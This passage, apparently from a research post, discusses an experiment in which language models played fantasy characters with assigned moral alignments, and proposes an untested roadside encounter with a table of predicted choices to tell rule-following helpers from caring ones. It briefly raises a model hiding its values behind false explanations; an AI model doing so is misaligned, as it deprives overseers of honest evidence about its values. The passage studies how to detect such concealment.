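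The dungeon experiment offers little evidence on this. The simulated players' questions about their surroundings did not help to identify their moral alignments, but nobody answered those questions. Starace and Soule had planned a system that would reply as the game's narrator but did not use it, and the players wrote each question without seeing earlier ones. The experiment therefore did not test a conversation about values.

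An easy next test would be to give the classifiers the players' justifications for their actions, but a higher score wouldn't prove that these were the real reasons. The reply format put the number of the chosen action before the justification. Language models produce text in order, so a player that followed this format had committed to an action before it began to justify it. The justifications could still help the classifiers identify the assigned character, since a Lawful Good character and a Chaotic Evil one may describe the same act differently.

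Starace and Soule suggest that observers ask players to explain their decisions and respond to hypothetical cases. They note that researchers have identified people's Myers-Briggs types from social media posts with 74 to 83% accuracy. But those people were writing freely about themselves, and a player who wanted to hide a value could give a false explanation as easily as a true one.

### An encounter for lawful and good helpers

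The following untested encounter combines several of these tools. It is meant to distinguish players who help because a rule requires it from players who help because they care.

The player finds a merchant with a broken wheel on an empty road. Mending it takes three turns. The merchant has no money, is leaving the country and will never meet the player again, and nobody else will find out what the player does. A covered notice beside the road states the local law on stopping to help. Before uncovering it, the player decides what to do for each of three possible notices, and the game then carries out the decision for the actual notice.

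| Moral alignment | Law requires help | No law on helping | Law forbids help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful Neutral | Help | Leave | Leave |
| Lawful Good | Help | Help | Leave |
| Neutral Good | Help | Help | Help |
| Neutral Evil | Leave | Leave | Leave |

An ordinary encounter resembles the first case, in which all three kinds of helper act alike. The other two cases distinguish them, because the lack of witnesses removes fear of punishment, and the merchant's poverty and departure remove hope of a reward. The three turns deter players who want to finish quickly, but equally in all three cases, so the differences between a player's answers are still informative unless the player always leaves.

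The law forbidding the act must not protect anyone. If it existed to stop the spread of plague, a good player might obey it out of compassion. The stated reason could instead be that the duke dislikes seeing carts repaired on his road. The prediction for Lawful Good players is the least certain, because some of them may think that goodness requires breaking such a law. If they split between obeying and breaking it, the label probably covers two different priorities.

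The encounter doesn't separate every moral alignment. Chaotic Good players should make the same choices as Neutral Good players, and Lawful Evil players may obey the law as Lawful Neutral players do. True Neutral is too loosely defined for a firm prediction. Presenting the three cases together also makes it obvious to players that the law matters, so it would be safer to spread them across separate encounters.

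Players won't follow the table perfectly. If each answer matched it 80% of the time, independently, one encounter would distinguish Lawful Neutral from Neutral Good players with 80% accuracy, and three would raise this to about 90%. If the law required help in every encounter, accuracy would stay at 50% however many encounters there were. If simulated players of the two alignments gave the same answers even when the law forbade helping, the problem would be in how the language model played them, and a better classifier wouldn't solve it.
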